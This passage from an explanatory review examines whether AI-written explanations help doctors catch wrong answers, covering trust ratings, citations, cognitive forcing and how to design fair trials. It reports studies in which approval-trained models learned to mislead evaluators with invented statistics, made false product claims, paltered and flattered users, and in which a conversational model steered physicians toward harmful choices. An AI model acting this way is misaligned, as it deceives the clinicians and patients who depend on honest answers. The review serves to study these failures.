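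In a preliminary round with 11 other physicians, scores for the accuracy of a diagnosis and the soundness of its reasoning correlated at 0.76. Good reasoning may well lead to good diagnoses, but the correlation could also arise because physicians rate the reasoning more generously when they agree with the diagnosis, or believe a diagnosis because the reasoning reads well.

### When is self-reported trust useless as a measure of benefit?

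Higher average trust or confidence doesn't show that an explanation helps if the explanation could raise it equally for right and wrong answers. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time, and doctors rate how likely each of its answers is to be right. If an explanation raises their ratings equally for right and wrong answers, the average rises, but the doctors are no better at telling which answers are right.

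| | Average rating of right answers | Average rating of wrong answers | Average overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 70% | 60% | 68% |
| Explanation A | 80% | 70% | 78% |
| Explanation B | 72% | 40% | 66% |

Explanation A raises the doctors' average confidence by ten points, to near the AI's true accuracy of 80%, but it doesn't help them spot errors. They still rate right answers only ten points above wrong ones. Explanation B makes them slightly less confident overall and much better at identifying wrong answers. Explanation A would still do better in a survey or a simple check of average calibration.

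Ratings of helpfulness have the same weakness. In the false-trust experiment, people said that one-sided justifications helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer in 83.0% of cases, compared with 72.4% for dual explanations and 56.5% for full traces. Yet only the traces came from the process that produced the answer, and accuracy was slightly higher with them than with one-sided justifications.

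Ratings of individual traces were even more misleading. When people called a trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they called it unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. Most of the answers whose traces they found unhelpful were wrong, so finding a trace unhelpful was a useful warning. However, people rated the traces after deciding whether to accept the answers, so they may have called a trace helpful only because they had accepted its conclusion.

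People's reports of how carefully they thought are also unreliable. In the experiment by Fernandes and colleagues, participants who reported more planning, monitoring and evaluation of their thinking overestimated their scores slightly more (correlation 0.18). Participants' estimates of how many problems they had solved were almost unrelated to the number they had actually solved (correlations of 0.07 to 0.10). Asking doctors whether they checked the AI's answer carefully may therefore reveal little about whether they did. Cohen and colleagues likewise found that trust, confidence and the perceived clarity of explanations were poor predictors of how well people and AI performed together.

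Self-reports are informative when researchers collect one for each answer and compare it with whether the answer was correct, as in the table above. A hospital can also reasonably measure average trust to learn whether doctors will use a tool at all. To find out whether explanations help the doctors, the hospital has to include cases where the AI is wrong and count how many of those errors the doctors catch with and without explanations.

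## Why do explanations make wrong answers look justified?

A language model that has given a wrong answer can usually write a plausible argument for it. DeepSeek V3 did so on request for wrong exam answers in the false-trust experiment, as did GPT-4V for wrong diagnoses of skin photographs. The more often a model's mistakes come with convincing explanations, the less a convincing explanation should reassure a doctor.

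Suppose a model is right 80% of the time and writes a convincing explanation for 90% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. In 100 cases, a doctor will see convincing explanations for 72 right answers and 16 wrong ones. An answer with a convincing explanation then has an 82% chance of being right (72 in 88), barely more than the 80% the doctor could have assumed without reading the explanation. An unconvincing explanation is more informative, because it accompanies 8 right answers and 4 wrong ones, which lowers the chance to 67%.

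### Arguments for both sides

In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, news headlines followed by "This is TRUE because" or "This is FALSE because" and had it finish the sentence. After discarding weaker attempts, they had 28 headlines, each with one argument for the right verdict and one for the wrong one. The right and wrong arguments did not differ detectably in length, tone, reading level or subjectivity, so style gave readers little help in telling them apart.

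An example from a preprint of this work, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), concerns the statement that the black box in a plane is black. GPT-3 explained that this was true because the box has a matte black coating, and that it was false because the box is bright orange to make it easier to find after a crash. Flight recorders are in fact orange. But the researchers' example lists the statement as true, and so labels the correct explanation deceptive. With both arguments in front of them, they seem to have picked the wrong one. (The published results cover only the headlines.)

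### Does training on human approval reward convincing text?

Developers train chatbots partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two responses, a second model learns to predict which one they will prefer, and the chatbot learns to write responses that this model scores highly. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues, without an experiment of its own, that raters often choose a confident but slightly wrong response over an accurate one with caveats. A rater who can't tell whether an explanation of a drug interaction is correct can only judge it by how correct it sounds.

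Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this idea on small open models. In one task, a model answered two-option questions about long passages and wrote an argument for each choice. Thirty-five people had three minutes per question to decide which option was right. In another task, ten students had ten minutes to check each program a model had written. After RLHF, people approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs, although correctness had hardly improved.

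| Task | What the training rewarded | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Predicted judgments of such arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions | Predicted preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training made the model's mistakes harder to notice. Before training, one argument began by defending option A and ended by defending option B, while arguments written after training kept to one side more consistently. The invented evidence also became more convincing. On a question about open-access journals, the trained model chose the wrong option and supported it with made-up statistics about the British and Australian economies. One evaluator agreed with the answer and cited the statistics as a reason.

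However, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) found serious flaws in the experiment. In the question-answering task, the training software had cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. The model that scored the arguments never received the passage. The training could therefore reward arguments for sounding good but could hardly reward correct answers.

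When Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three settings with full passages and a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the training no longer raised the reward while reducing correctness. They did not repeat the tests with people. They accept that training on human feedback can create incentives to mislead, but doubt that we can learn much about ordinary training from the original experiment.

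When they reconstructed the original setup, they also trained a real model that behaved much like the hypothetical one in the warfarin example, which chooses option A whatever the question. It gave the same letter about 98% of the time, although its task was to argue for each choice.

The critique is convincing about ordinary training. But the original results are still useful evidence of what happens when training rewards arguments that the judge can't check, because human judges accepted more of the wrong outputs. Raters without medical knowledge are in a similar position when they compare two explanations of a diagnosis.

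In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) later found a related effect in small Llama models trained with a different reward, immediate user satisfaction. In their scenarios, a shopper wanted a product with a particular feature. When the product data showed that the cheapest item lacked the feature, Llama-3-8B claimed the item had it in 11.8% of cases before the training and 67.9% afterwards. When the data did not mention the feature, the share of such claims rose from 20.9% to 84.5%.

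The model had apparently retained the information, since its probabilities on multiple-choice questions about the product changed less than its claims did. Liang and colleagues conclude that it had become less committed to reporting the truth. They also found that prompting models to reason step by step increased "empty rhetoric" (fluent text with no substance) and "paltering" (using true statements to mislead). A chest X-ray explanation that accurately describes a cloudy area but attributes it to the wrong disease misleads much as paltering does, even if no training encouraged it.

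Training on approval can also encourage a model to justify whatever the user already believes. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites Sharma and colleagues' finding that raters favoured responses matching the user's beliefs. It also cites a 2025 experiment in which models complied with illogical medical requests up to 100% of the time, and notes that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) warns that this kind of agreement can validate incorrect decisions. For example, a doctor who suggests the wrong antibiotic might get a well-written argument for it.

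It is unclear how strongly this affects current chatbots, because the experiments used small models and simple rewards, and developers now train their models on many other signals.

### Does any reason work better than none?

People sometimes respond to the presence of a reason without considering whether it is a good one. Danry and colleagues cite a 1978 experiment by Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, in which people at a photocopier were more likely to let a stranger go first if the stranger added "because I have to make copies", which explains nothing. Adding this reason helped when the stranger had a few pages to copy but not when there were many, so people seem to have considered the reason more carefully when agreeing meant a longer wait. Folkes described a 1985 follow-up as only a partial replication.

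Citations can also make an answer seem justified without supporting it. Chanda and colleagues report that a 2025 study by Ding and colleagues found that citations raised people's trust in a model's answers even when the citations were randomly selected. The participants were not experts, and they reported their trust rather than making decisions. Kim and colleagues measured behaviour and found that clickable sources made people rely less on wrong answers.

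The headline experiment shows more directly what a bad argument adds to a wrong verdict. Danry and colleagues had 589 people in the United States rate 20 headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, participants saw an AI's verdict, which was wrong about half the time, and could revise their rating. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see the verdict alone or with GPT-3's argument for it.

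| Headline and wrong verdict | Effect of the verdict alone on belief | Further effect of the argument |
|---|---|---|
| False headline, called true | +0.71 | +0.32 |
| True headline, called false | −1.72 | −0.72 |

The figures for true headlines look too large, because together they would be a drop of 2.44 on a scale with a four-point range. They may be interaction terms, which have to be added to the figures in the row above. The drops would then be about 1.0 and 0.4. On either reading, the verdict caused most of the drop, and adding the argument made the verdict's effect about 40–45% larger. This is good evidence that a wrong explanation can do more harm than a wrong answer alone, although the researchers had deliberately selected GPT-3's better arguments.

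They also report that deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs more than honest ones did, and suggest that novelty and emotional content may be responsible. A simpler reason is that honest explanations often had less room to change readers' ratings. A reader who rates a true headline 4 out of 5 can go up by only one point if the AI calls it true, but down by three if the AI calls it false.

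Readers did respond to the quality of the arguments. Danry and colleagues call an explanation logically valid if the verdict must be right whenever the explanation is true. "Ciprofloxacin raises the risk of bleeding more than the other three antibiotics" is a valid argument for choosing ciprofloxacin in the warfarin question, although the statement is false. "The kidneys clear much of the ciprofloxacin" is true but does not support that choice. When the AI wrongly called a headline true, readers believed the headline 0.35 points less if the explanation was invalid than if it was valid (p = 0.02). That difference is about as large as the average effect of adding an explanation, so the presence of a reason can't account for the whole effect.

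Invalid arguments were not clearly less persuasive than valid ones when the AI called a true headline false. Danry and colleagues infer that an argument must be logical to convince people of something false, but not to make them doubt something true. This would be worrying in medicine, where bad advice can do harm by making a doctor doubt a correct diagnosis. But the estimate for true headlines was uncertain (−0.31, p = 0.13), and the lack of a statistically significant effect there is weak evidence that the effect differs between true and false headlines.

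### Does fluent text create a feeling of understanding?

An explanation can make readers feel they understand a subject when they have only followed the sentences. Psychologists use the term "illusion of explanatory depth" for a related tendency, in which people overestimate how well they understand complex things. Columbia DBMI quotes a similar explanation for lay people's losses in the dermatology experiment: fluent text can make an answer "feel more reasonable without making it more correct".

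One result from the headline experiment fits this idea. Participants who said they knew more about a headline's topic were more likely to believe false headlines that came with a deceptive explanation (p = 0.02). Danry and colleagues suspect that they were overconfident. But participants rated their knowledge after seeing the AI's feedback, so the explanation may have made them feel knowledgeable. Doing better on a test of resisting intuitive but wrong answers did not detectably protect participants from deceptive explanations.

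The experiment by Steyvers and colleagues is probably the best evidence on this point, since longer explanations made people more confident but no better at recognising right answers. But length isn't the same as fluency, so researchers would have to give people the same reasons in smooth and clumsy wording to find out how much fluency matters.

### When a citation seems to support a wrong answer

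A citation should be harder to fake than an argument because the doctor can read the source. Chanda and colleagues also examined how the 46 physicians in their experiment used the dermatology assistant's citations. Each physician answered 16 questions. Before deciding whether to change an answer, they rated whether each of up to five cited passages contained enough information to support the assistant's answer.

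With the assistant's help, 37 of the 46 physicians became more accurate. But how they treated its advice depended heavily on whether they thought at least one passage supported it.

| | At least one citation judged supportive | No citation judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Only the assistant right: physician adopted its answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Only the physician right: physician kept own answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

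The physicians abandoned their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases when a citation seemed to support a wrong one, compared with 2 of 25 when no citation seemed to.

They had good reason to be influenced by the citations. Three physicians rated the citations for each of 192 questions. The assistant was right 92.9% of the time when most of them found at least one citation supportive, and 65.8% of the time otherwise. But those percentages also imply that 11 of its 24 wrong answers, nearly half, had a citation that most of the raters found supportive.

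Physicians were still more likely to be right if they followed an answer whose citation seemed to support it. The table includes 144 such decisions in which either the physician or the assistant was right, but not both, and the assistant was right in 121 of them (84%). A physician who always deferred in these cases would correct 121 errors and lose 23 right answers. That isn't careless, though it may do more harm than good if the lost answers concern melanomas.

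The physicians were arguably too sceptical when no citation seemed to support the assistant's answer. The assistant was right in 50 of those 75 decisions, but they adopted its answer in only 17 of the 50. By rejecting its answers, they kept 23 right answers but missed 33 corrections.

### Why this is only an association

According to the abstract, resistance to wrong answers "fell from 92% to 34.8%" when the answers appeared to have support. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion that the experiment can't establish that the citations caused this drop, although the abstract's wording suggests they did.

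The physicians themselves rated the citations, after seeing the assistant's answer. They had instructions to judge how well the citations supported the answer separately from whether they believed it, but that is hard to do. Physicians who had already begun to doubt their own diagnosis may have read a passage more generously and rated it higher because of that doubt. The two groups of decisions also involved different questions. Wrong answers with plausible sources may have been common on difficult questions, where physicians were less sure of their first answers and would have changed them more easily anyway.

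The numbers are also small. The 95% intervals for resistance run from 17.2% to 52.6% with perceived support and from 79.2% to 100% without it. The intervals don't overlap, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole gap, but the size of the gap is uncertain. The intervals account for repeated decisions by the same physician but not for several physicians answering the same question, so a few misleading questions could have produced many of the 15 reversals.

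Without a comparison group that saw no citations, it is unclear whether citations made physicians more or less likely overall to resist wrong answers. Good-looking citations may have lowered resistance, but poor ones may equally have raised it by warning physicians that something was wrong. In the second case, removing the citations would make physicians worse at catching errors. To settle this, researchers would have to assign the citations, pairing both right and wrong answers with passages that support them, merely match the topic or contradict them, and with no passage at all.

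The setting also differed from ordinary practice because the physicians had to rate every passage, the software highlighted the relevant sentences, and the names of the guidelines and textbooks were hidden. A busy doctor might see the name of a respected guideline and never open it. That could make citations more persuasive than they were in the experiment, and it would make it harder to notice that a passage doesn't support the answer.

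### How often do medical citations support the answer?

In the same experiment, physicians judged 60.6% of the cited passages supportive. For about one question in five, they found no supportive passage. The share of supportive passages may be lower in everyday use, because the questions came from the 45.5% of the exam set for which the system had classified its search results as sufficient. The ratings are also somewhat imprecise, since physicians' agreement on individual passages was low to moderate.

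Chanda and colleagues cite a 2025 audit, *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references*, as evidence that medical citations written by other models often fail to support the attached claims and sometimes contradict them.

Many citations that don't support the answer are probably still about the right subject. For example, a passage may confirm that ciprofloxacin interacts with warfarin but not compare it with the other three antibiotics. Chanda and colleagues suggest that such a citation may be more dangerous than none, because it makes the answer look verifiable. But a source can itself be wrong or out of date, or an old exam key can conflict with a newer guideline, so they go too far in saying that no source could truly have supported the assistant's wrong answers. In those cases, reading the passage carefully would not reveal the problem.

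### How much of the pull comes from the advice itself?

Wrong advice can mislead doctors even when it comes with no explanation. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), 223 physicians treated imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified each patient as highly or barely sensitive to a new drug, but it gave no reasons. The classification was meaningless because the drug's effect was the same in both groups. For each of 60 patients, the physicians decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

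| | Effective drug (70% recover with it, 20% without) | Useless drug (70% recover either way) |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 105 | 118 |
| "Highly sensitive" patients who got the drug | 89.3% | 78.3% |
| "Barely sensitive" patients who got the drug | 55.7% | 36.8% |
| Rated effectiveness in "highly sensitive" patients (0–100) | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness in "barely sensitive" patients (0–100) | 51.0 | 47.2 |
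| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

The label influenced both the physicians' opinions and the evidence they collected. With the useless drug, the average physician treated about 23 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and would have seen about 16 of them recover. The average physician also treated about 11 of the "barely sensitive" patients and would have seen about 8 recover. The recovery rate was 70% in both groups, but 16 successes can look more impressive than 8. To discover that the drug was useless, physicians had to compare treated patients with untreated ones, but they left only six or seven "highly sensitive" patients untreated.

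This pattern would explain why physicians who gave the useless drug more often also rated it as more effective. The correlation was 0.57 for "barely sensitive" patients and 0.23 for "highly sensitive" ones. Physicians who already believed in the drug would also have prescribed it more, so the correlation doesn't prove that giving the drug changed their opinion.

An explanation that names a feature may similarly steer what the reader notices. A reader who is told that one half of a mole doesn't match the other will look for asymmetry and probably find some, because few moles are perfectly symmetrical. The reader may then count this as independent confirmation, although the explanation suggested where to look. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. Chanda and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Prinster and colleagues in which heat maps made radiologists accept AI diagnoses faster,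 whether the diagnoses were right or wrong. The heat maps may have focused the radiologists' attention, or they may just have reassured them.

The physicians in the drug experiment had no medical history or laboratory results to check the label against, and no warning that the AI might be unreliable. Trusting it at first was sensible, and they would have had more information about real patients. The result still matters for interpreting other experiments, because Vinas and colleagues found that wrong advice strongly affected physicians who saw no explanation. *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, 2026) reports that physicians made harmful choices at 49% of targeted decision points when a model steered them towards harm in conversation, compared with 2% when it steered them towards correct options.

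Explanations therefore seem to account for only part of the harm. In the headline experiment, the argument added less than half as much as the verdict alone did, and the radiologists repeated GPT-4's wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with a nearly bare answer. If a hospital hid the explanations but kept showing the answers, doctors would probably still accept many of the wrong ones.

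## Which ways of presenting explanations help readers catch errors?

Explanations seem to help readers catch errors when checking the explanation takes much less work than solving the case again. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that, for individual decisions, this ease of checking matters more than whether the explanation is faithful. Fok and Weld sorted 29 published results by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. In all five where it did, people working with the AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three it was true even without the explanation.

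The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed verification. The five successes also came from mazes, trivia and other question-answering tasks, not clinical work.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested the idea by changing how hard checking was. In five studies, 731 lay people solved mazes with a simulated AI. In easy mazes, people accepted wrong answers equally often with and without an explanation. In harder mazes, explanations reduced this, and they worked better when they were easier to follow. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when being right paid more. In rough terms, checking is worth the effort when

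cost of checking < p × q × L

where p is the chance that the AI is wrong, q is the chance that the check would reveal the error and L is the loss from acting on a wrong answer. One consequence is that better models give readers less reason to check, because p falls. A busy doctor also bears the cost of checking, while the patient bears most of the loss.

### A dose calculation and a rare diagnosis

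Suppose a chatbot recommends 20 mL of amoxicillin twice a day for a child who weighs 20 kg and has an ear infection. It explains that the child needs 80 mg per kilogram a day, or 1,600 mg, and that the syrup contains 400 mg in 5 mL, so 1,600 mg is 20 mL. A doctor can check the weight against the child's chart, look up the dose and redo the arithmetic in about a minute. The doctor would then see that 20 mL is the amount for the whole day, so each dose should be 10 mL.

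Suppose the chatbot diagnoses acute intermittent porphyria, a rare metabolic disease, in a woman with attacks of abdominal pain, confusion and weakness. It explains that porphyria causes all three symptoms. The doctor can confirm this in a textbook, but other diseases cause the same symptoms. Most of the work of diagnosis is ruling those diseases out, so the explanation saves little effort. It would be more useful if it named a test that could confirm or rule out porphyria, such as measuring porphobilinogen in her urine during an attack.

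For some yes-or-no questions, readers can easily check only one of the two answers. As Fok and Weld point out, a highlighted path can prove that a maze has a way out, but a blocked path doesn't prove that it has none. Similarly, a reader can confirm that two drugs interact from one line in a drug reference, but has to check 45 pairs to confirm that no two of a patient's ten drugs interact.

### What a remedy has to achieve

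A good remedy raises resistance to wrong advice without lowering adoption of correct advice. This is difficult because anything that makes readers more sceptical is likely to affect both. The net change in right decisions per 100 cases is

a × (change in adoption) + b × (change in resistance)

where a is the number of cases in which only the AI is right at first and b is the number in which only the reader is. Suppose a remedy raises resistance by 15 points and lowers adoption by 5. For the imaginary reader at the start, with a = 24 and b = 14, it adds about one right decision (−1.2 + 2.1 = 0.9). With a more accurate AI, say a = 30 and b = 3, it loses about one (−1.5 + 0.45 = −1.05). It would then be worthwhile only if losing a right answer did more than three times as much harm as missing a correction.

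### Requiring the reader's own answer first

Cognitive forcing means designing a system so that people have to think before they can accept its advice, for example by answering first. A doctor who answers first can then compare the advice with their own view. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) found that cognitive forcing reduced acceptance of wrong advice more than explanations alone did, particularly among people who enjoy demanding thinking. The study used a task about food, so it did not test medical decisions. Vasconcelos and colleagues note that forcing also reduced acceptance of correct advice, and that people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

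A test with clinicians was less encouraging. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026), 48 physicians and final-year medical students classified 40 heart recordings as normal or abnormal. Half saw the AI's label first, and half answered alone and could then revise. The researchers told everyone the AI was 96% accurate, but its real accuracy was 90% on the first ten recordings, then 60%, 50% and finally 0%.

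Answering before seeing the AI's output did not improve accuracy overall. On the last ten recordings, where the AI's label was wrong, participants who answered first were right 52.1% of the time, compared with 64.6% for those who saw the AI's output first. Based on the published standard deviations, the range for this 12.5-point difference is about −2 to 27 points, so it could be due to chance.

Once the AI became unreliable, seeing its labels made the participants less accurate. They also lost confidence in their first answers, although these stayed about equally accurate throughout. Only 12.5% of all participants reported without prompting that the AI had got worse. Participants seem to have doubted themselves more than the AI. However, the AI gave no reasons they could check, and a system that is always wrong is an extreme case.

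*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) also found no benefit from answering first. In the trial, 70 physicians diagnosed written cases with a customised version of GPT-4.

| | AI first | Physician first |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 85% | 82% |
| Time per case | 631 seconds | 688 seconds |

Both differences could be due to chance, but the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps (interval 1.1 to 16). The AI alone scored at least as well as either group, so following it was usually sensible. The trial doesn't show which order works better when the AI is wrong. In the dermatology experiments, participants deferred to the advice more when they saw it first, but they were not detectably less accurate.

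A doctor's first answer can also influence the AI. In Everett and colleagues' trial, physicians who answered first gave their answers to the model. In a sample of 29 such cases, the model's supposedly independent list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first.

In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) gave 21 configurations of eight models difficult published cases, along with notes from a fictional clinician who had missed the diagnosis. The notes lowered the share of diagnosis lists that included the right answer by 5.4 percentage points on average and by 29.8 points for GPT-4o, even though the models had instructions to do their own analysis. Telling the model that the clinician was unsure restored accuracy in the three newer models they tried. A hospital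 that wants an independent second opinion should therefore record the doctor's first answer but not show it to the model.

### Showing uncertainty

A warning that appears with every answer can't help a reader decide which answers to check. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) gave 186 medical students ambiguous cases with two possible diagnoses. After each student chose one, a message attributed to ChatGPT explained why the other was correct. Students switched in 15.9% of cases with the warning and 15.3% without it. They were already sceptical, so the warning couldn't have reduced switching much. Because the cases were ambiguous, the study also couldn't show whether students were more likely to reject wrong advice than right advice.

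Rating each answer separately seems more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of this approach with 72 physicians who had trained in using AI. Each physician assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, serious errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, an accuracy rating and a traffic light based on the average judgment of three other models. That group scored 7.6 points higher on diagnostic reasoning (1.4 to 13.9).

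This is some of the best evidence for any remedy, because the trial was randomised, involved physicians and included plenty of wrong advice. But the 7.6-point figure combines cases with right and wrong advice, so it doesn't show whether the display also made physicians reject good recommendations. Other models may detect planted errors more easily than mistakes that models tend to share. A physician who just followed the traffic light would also have done better without checking anything.

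In a smaller experiment, reported in *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians reviewed areas that an AI had outlined on spinal scans. Displaying the AI's uncertainty raised their trust from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5 and cut the average review from 45 to 39 seconds. We can't tell from trust ratings and review times whether the physicians concentrated on the doubtful areas or checked less.

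### Pointing out evidence against the answer

An explanation that includes evidence against the AI's answer gives the reader something specific to check. In the porphyria case, it might include the woman's normal porphobilinogen result from her last attack, which the doctor could confirm in her record within seconds. Lay people accepted fewer wrong answers with dual explanations than with one-sided ones, but they also accepted fewer right answers.

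Everett and colleagues built a system that, after the physician and the AI had each assessed a case, displayed a table of the proposed diagnoses with the evidence for and against each. Among physicians who answered first, scores on the diagnosis and next steps then rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. But these physicians had also just seen the AI's own diagnoses, which could account for most of the improvement.

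The researchers credit their design because an earlier trial with the same cases found no significant benefit from ordinary access to GPT-4. This comparison is weak evidence because the participants, model version and procedure also differed. Testing the table would require a group that saw the same AI diagnoses without it.

### Flagging disagreement between repeated answers

If a model gives conflicting answers to the same question, at least one is wrong, so a developer can run the question several times and flag answers that vary. Lopez and colleagues tried a stricter version that removed inconsistent recommendations. Their fictional clinician's notes included harmful next steps, and they measured how often the models repeated these over 20 runs. They then kept only the steps that a model had repeated in more than half of its runs.

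| Potential harm of the step | Repeated in an average run | Left after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 58.4% | 21.8% |
| Moderate | 54.6% | 23.0% |
| Severe | 41.0% | 9.7% |
| Death | 32.1% | 5.3% |

These are large reductions, but no doctors took part, and the figures don't measure how many good recommendations the filter would remove. Running a model 20 times also costs roughly 20 times as much. The filter misses mistakes that a model makes consistently. GPT-4o repeated the potentially fatal steps 77.8% of the time on average, so the filter must have left more than half of them.

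Flagging answers that may be wrong would leave the decision to the reader. Suppose an AI is right in 80 of 100 cases, and the flags mark 10 of its 20 wrong answers and 8 of its 80 right ones. A doctor who solves the 18 flagged cases again could catch ten errors, whereas 18 cases picked at random would contain about four. But the other ten errors are among the unflagged answers, which the doctor may now trust more.

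Readers may be able to use flags that mark conflicts between a model's repeated answers. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, lay people noticed contradictions within a single explanation, but the experiment didn't test conflicts between repeated answers.

### Quoting the exact source passage

A quotation can let readers check an answer by reading one sentence. If the amoxicillin answer had come with a line from a dosing guide stating that the daily amount should be split into two doses, the doctor could have seen which step was missing. Fok and Weld describe short factual answers accompanied by a passage from a trusted source as a rare case where highlighted text lets readers verify the answer. By contrast, highlighting the words that influenced an AI's verdict on a review shows what the AI relied on but not whether the verdict is right.

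Kim and colleagues found that clickable sources made lay participants rely less on wrong answers and somewhat more on right ones. But they also cite a study in which people rarely clicked on such links. Quoting the source passage beside the answer removes the need to click, although readers still have to judge whether the passage settles the question.

In Chanda and colleagues' dermatology assistant experiment, physicians' final answers were right 87.7% of the time when they judged at least one passage supportive and 65.5% of the time otherwise. The experiment had no comparison group without passages, which makes this evidence harder to interpret.

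### Training clinicians to use AI

Training should teach clinicians where models fail and how to check them, but trials that train every participant can't show whether the training works. NEJM Clinician describes a trial in which 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received ChatGPT recommendations with planted errors still scored significantly lower than those who received error-free ones. The course didn't fully protect them from the errors, although they might have scored even lower without it.

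*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* has the same limitation, since all 60 participants had received LLM training. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 185 medical students heard a lecture on AI's abilities and limits before working on a case. Their accuracy rose after they consulted a chatbot, but the chatbot alone could have caused this. Qazi and colleagues' physicians had also been trained, so the benefit of the traffic lights was in addition to any effect of the training.

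### A specification for a fair test

| Feature of the test | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The same AI answers in every group that sees advice | Better advice could otherwise look like a better explanation |
| A group that sees only the answer | It separates the effect of the explanation from that of the answer |
| A group without AI | It shows how often clinicians make the AI's mistakes on their own |
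| A known share of wrong answers, in random order | Too few errors would make resistance impossible to measure |
| Separate results for right and wrong advice | An average can hide gains and losses that cancel out |

With post-hoc explanations, researchers can easily keep the answers the same by saving each one, right or wrong, and then having the model explain it. They should also tell every group the AI's true accuracy. Vinas and colleagues did not tell the physicians in their study whether the AI had been validated, and suspect that most assumed it had.

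Asking all participants for a first answer subjects every group to cognitive forcing. The group without AI can serve as the baseline instead, as in the voice assistant trial by Cusacovich and colleagues. Researchers should also record how long each task takes, since consultations with the visible assistant took 10.7% longer in that trial.

Two recent results show why studies should report responses to correct and incorrect advice separately. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) found in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* that misleading explanations lowered accuracy among 111 medical students, while correct ones did not significantly improve it. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists resisted wrong advice in 85.6% of cases but adopted correct advice in only 10%, so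 reporting only their resistance would have made them seem to use AI very well.

The number of clinicians a test needs depends largely on the share of AI answers that are wrong. Suppose researchers want an 80% chance of detecting that an explanation raises the share of wrong answers clinicians reject from 50% to 65%. They need about 167 decisions on wrong answers in each group. If each clinician sees 20 cases, that takes 28 clinicians per group when the AI is wrong in six cases and 167 when it is wrong in one. Both numbers are minimums, because decisions by the same clinician tend to be similar. Researchers can add errors so that they need fewer clinicians, then weight the results for right and wrong answers by the AI's real error rate. But clinicians who see a wrong answer in every third or fourth case may become more suspicious than they would be at work, so the test could overstate how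 many errors they would catch there.

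## Should medicine rely on or require post-hoc explanations?

The case for letting clinicians use post-hoc explanations is reasonable, but the case for requiring one with every answer is weak. A language model can easily write a justification for almost any answer, so a rule that required only an explanation would keep few bad systems out of hospitals.

Researchers who have debated whether medicine should rely on or require post-hoc explanations mostly had heat maps, LIME and SHAP in mind. Some of their arguments apply even more strongly to written justifications, while others hardly apply.

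### The case against

Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the model everywhere would be the model itself. Hatherley and colleagues report that she also complained that heat maps show only "where the network is looking". A map can mark a shadow on a lung without showing whether the model classified it as a tumour or an old scar.

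The first argument works for an explanation that is a second model with its own predictions, such as LIME's fitted line, but not for a statement about a single answer. "The model chose A because it was listed first" could be entirely true, yet nobody could use that sentence in place of the model to answer the next question. So a written explanation need not be wrong, but nothing ensures that it is right. Anyone can calculate how badly LIME's line fits the model, as in the meningitis example, while a written justification comes with no such figure.

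Rudin's advice to use transparent models instead is hard to apply to language models. A transparent model can calculate a stroke risk from ten numbers, but it can't read a discharge letter and answer open questions about it. Taken strictly, her advice would keep language models out of high-stakes decisions. In a milder version, the language model would extract the findings from the letter, the doctor would correct them, and a transparent scoring rule would produce the recommendation. The explanation of the rule would then be exact, but this works only where a good rule exists.

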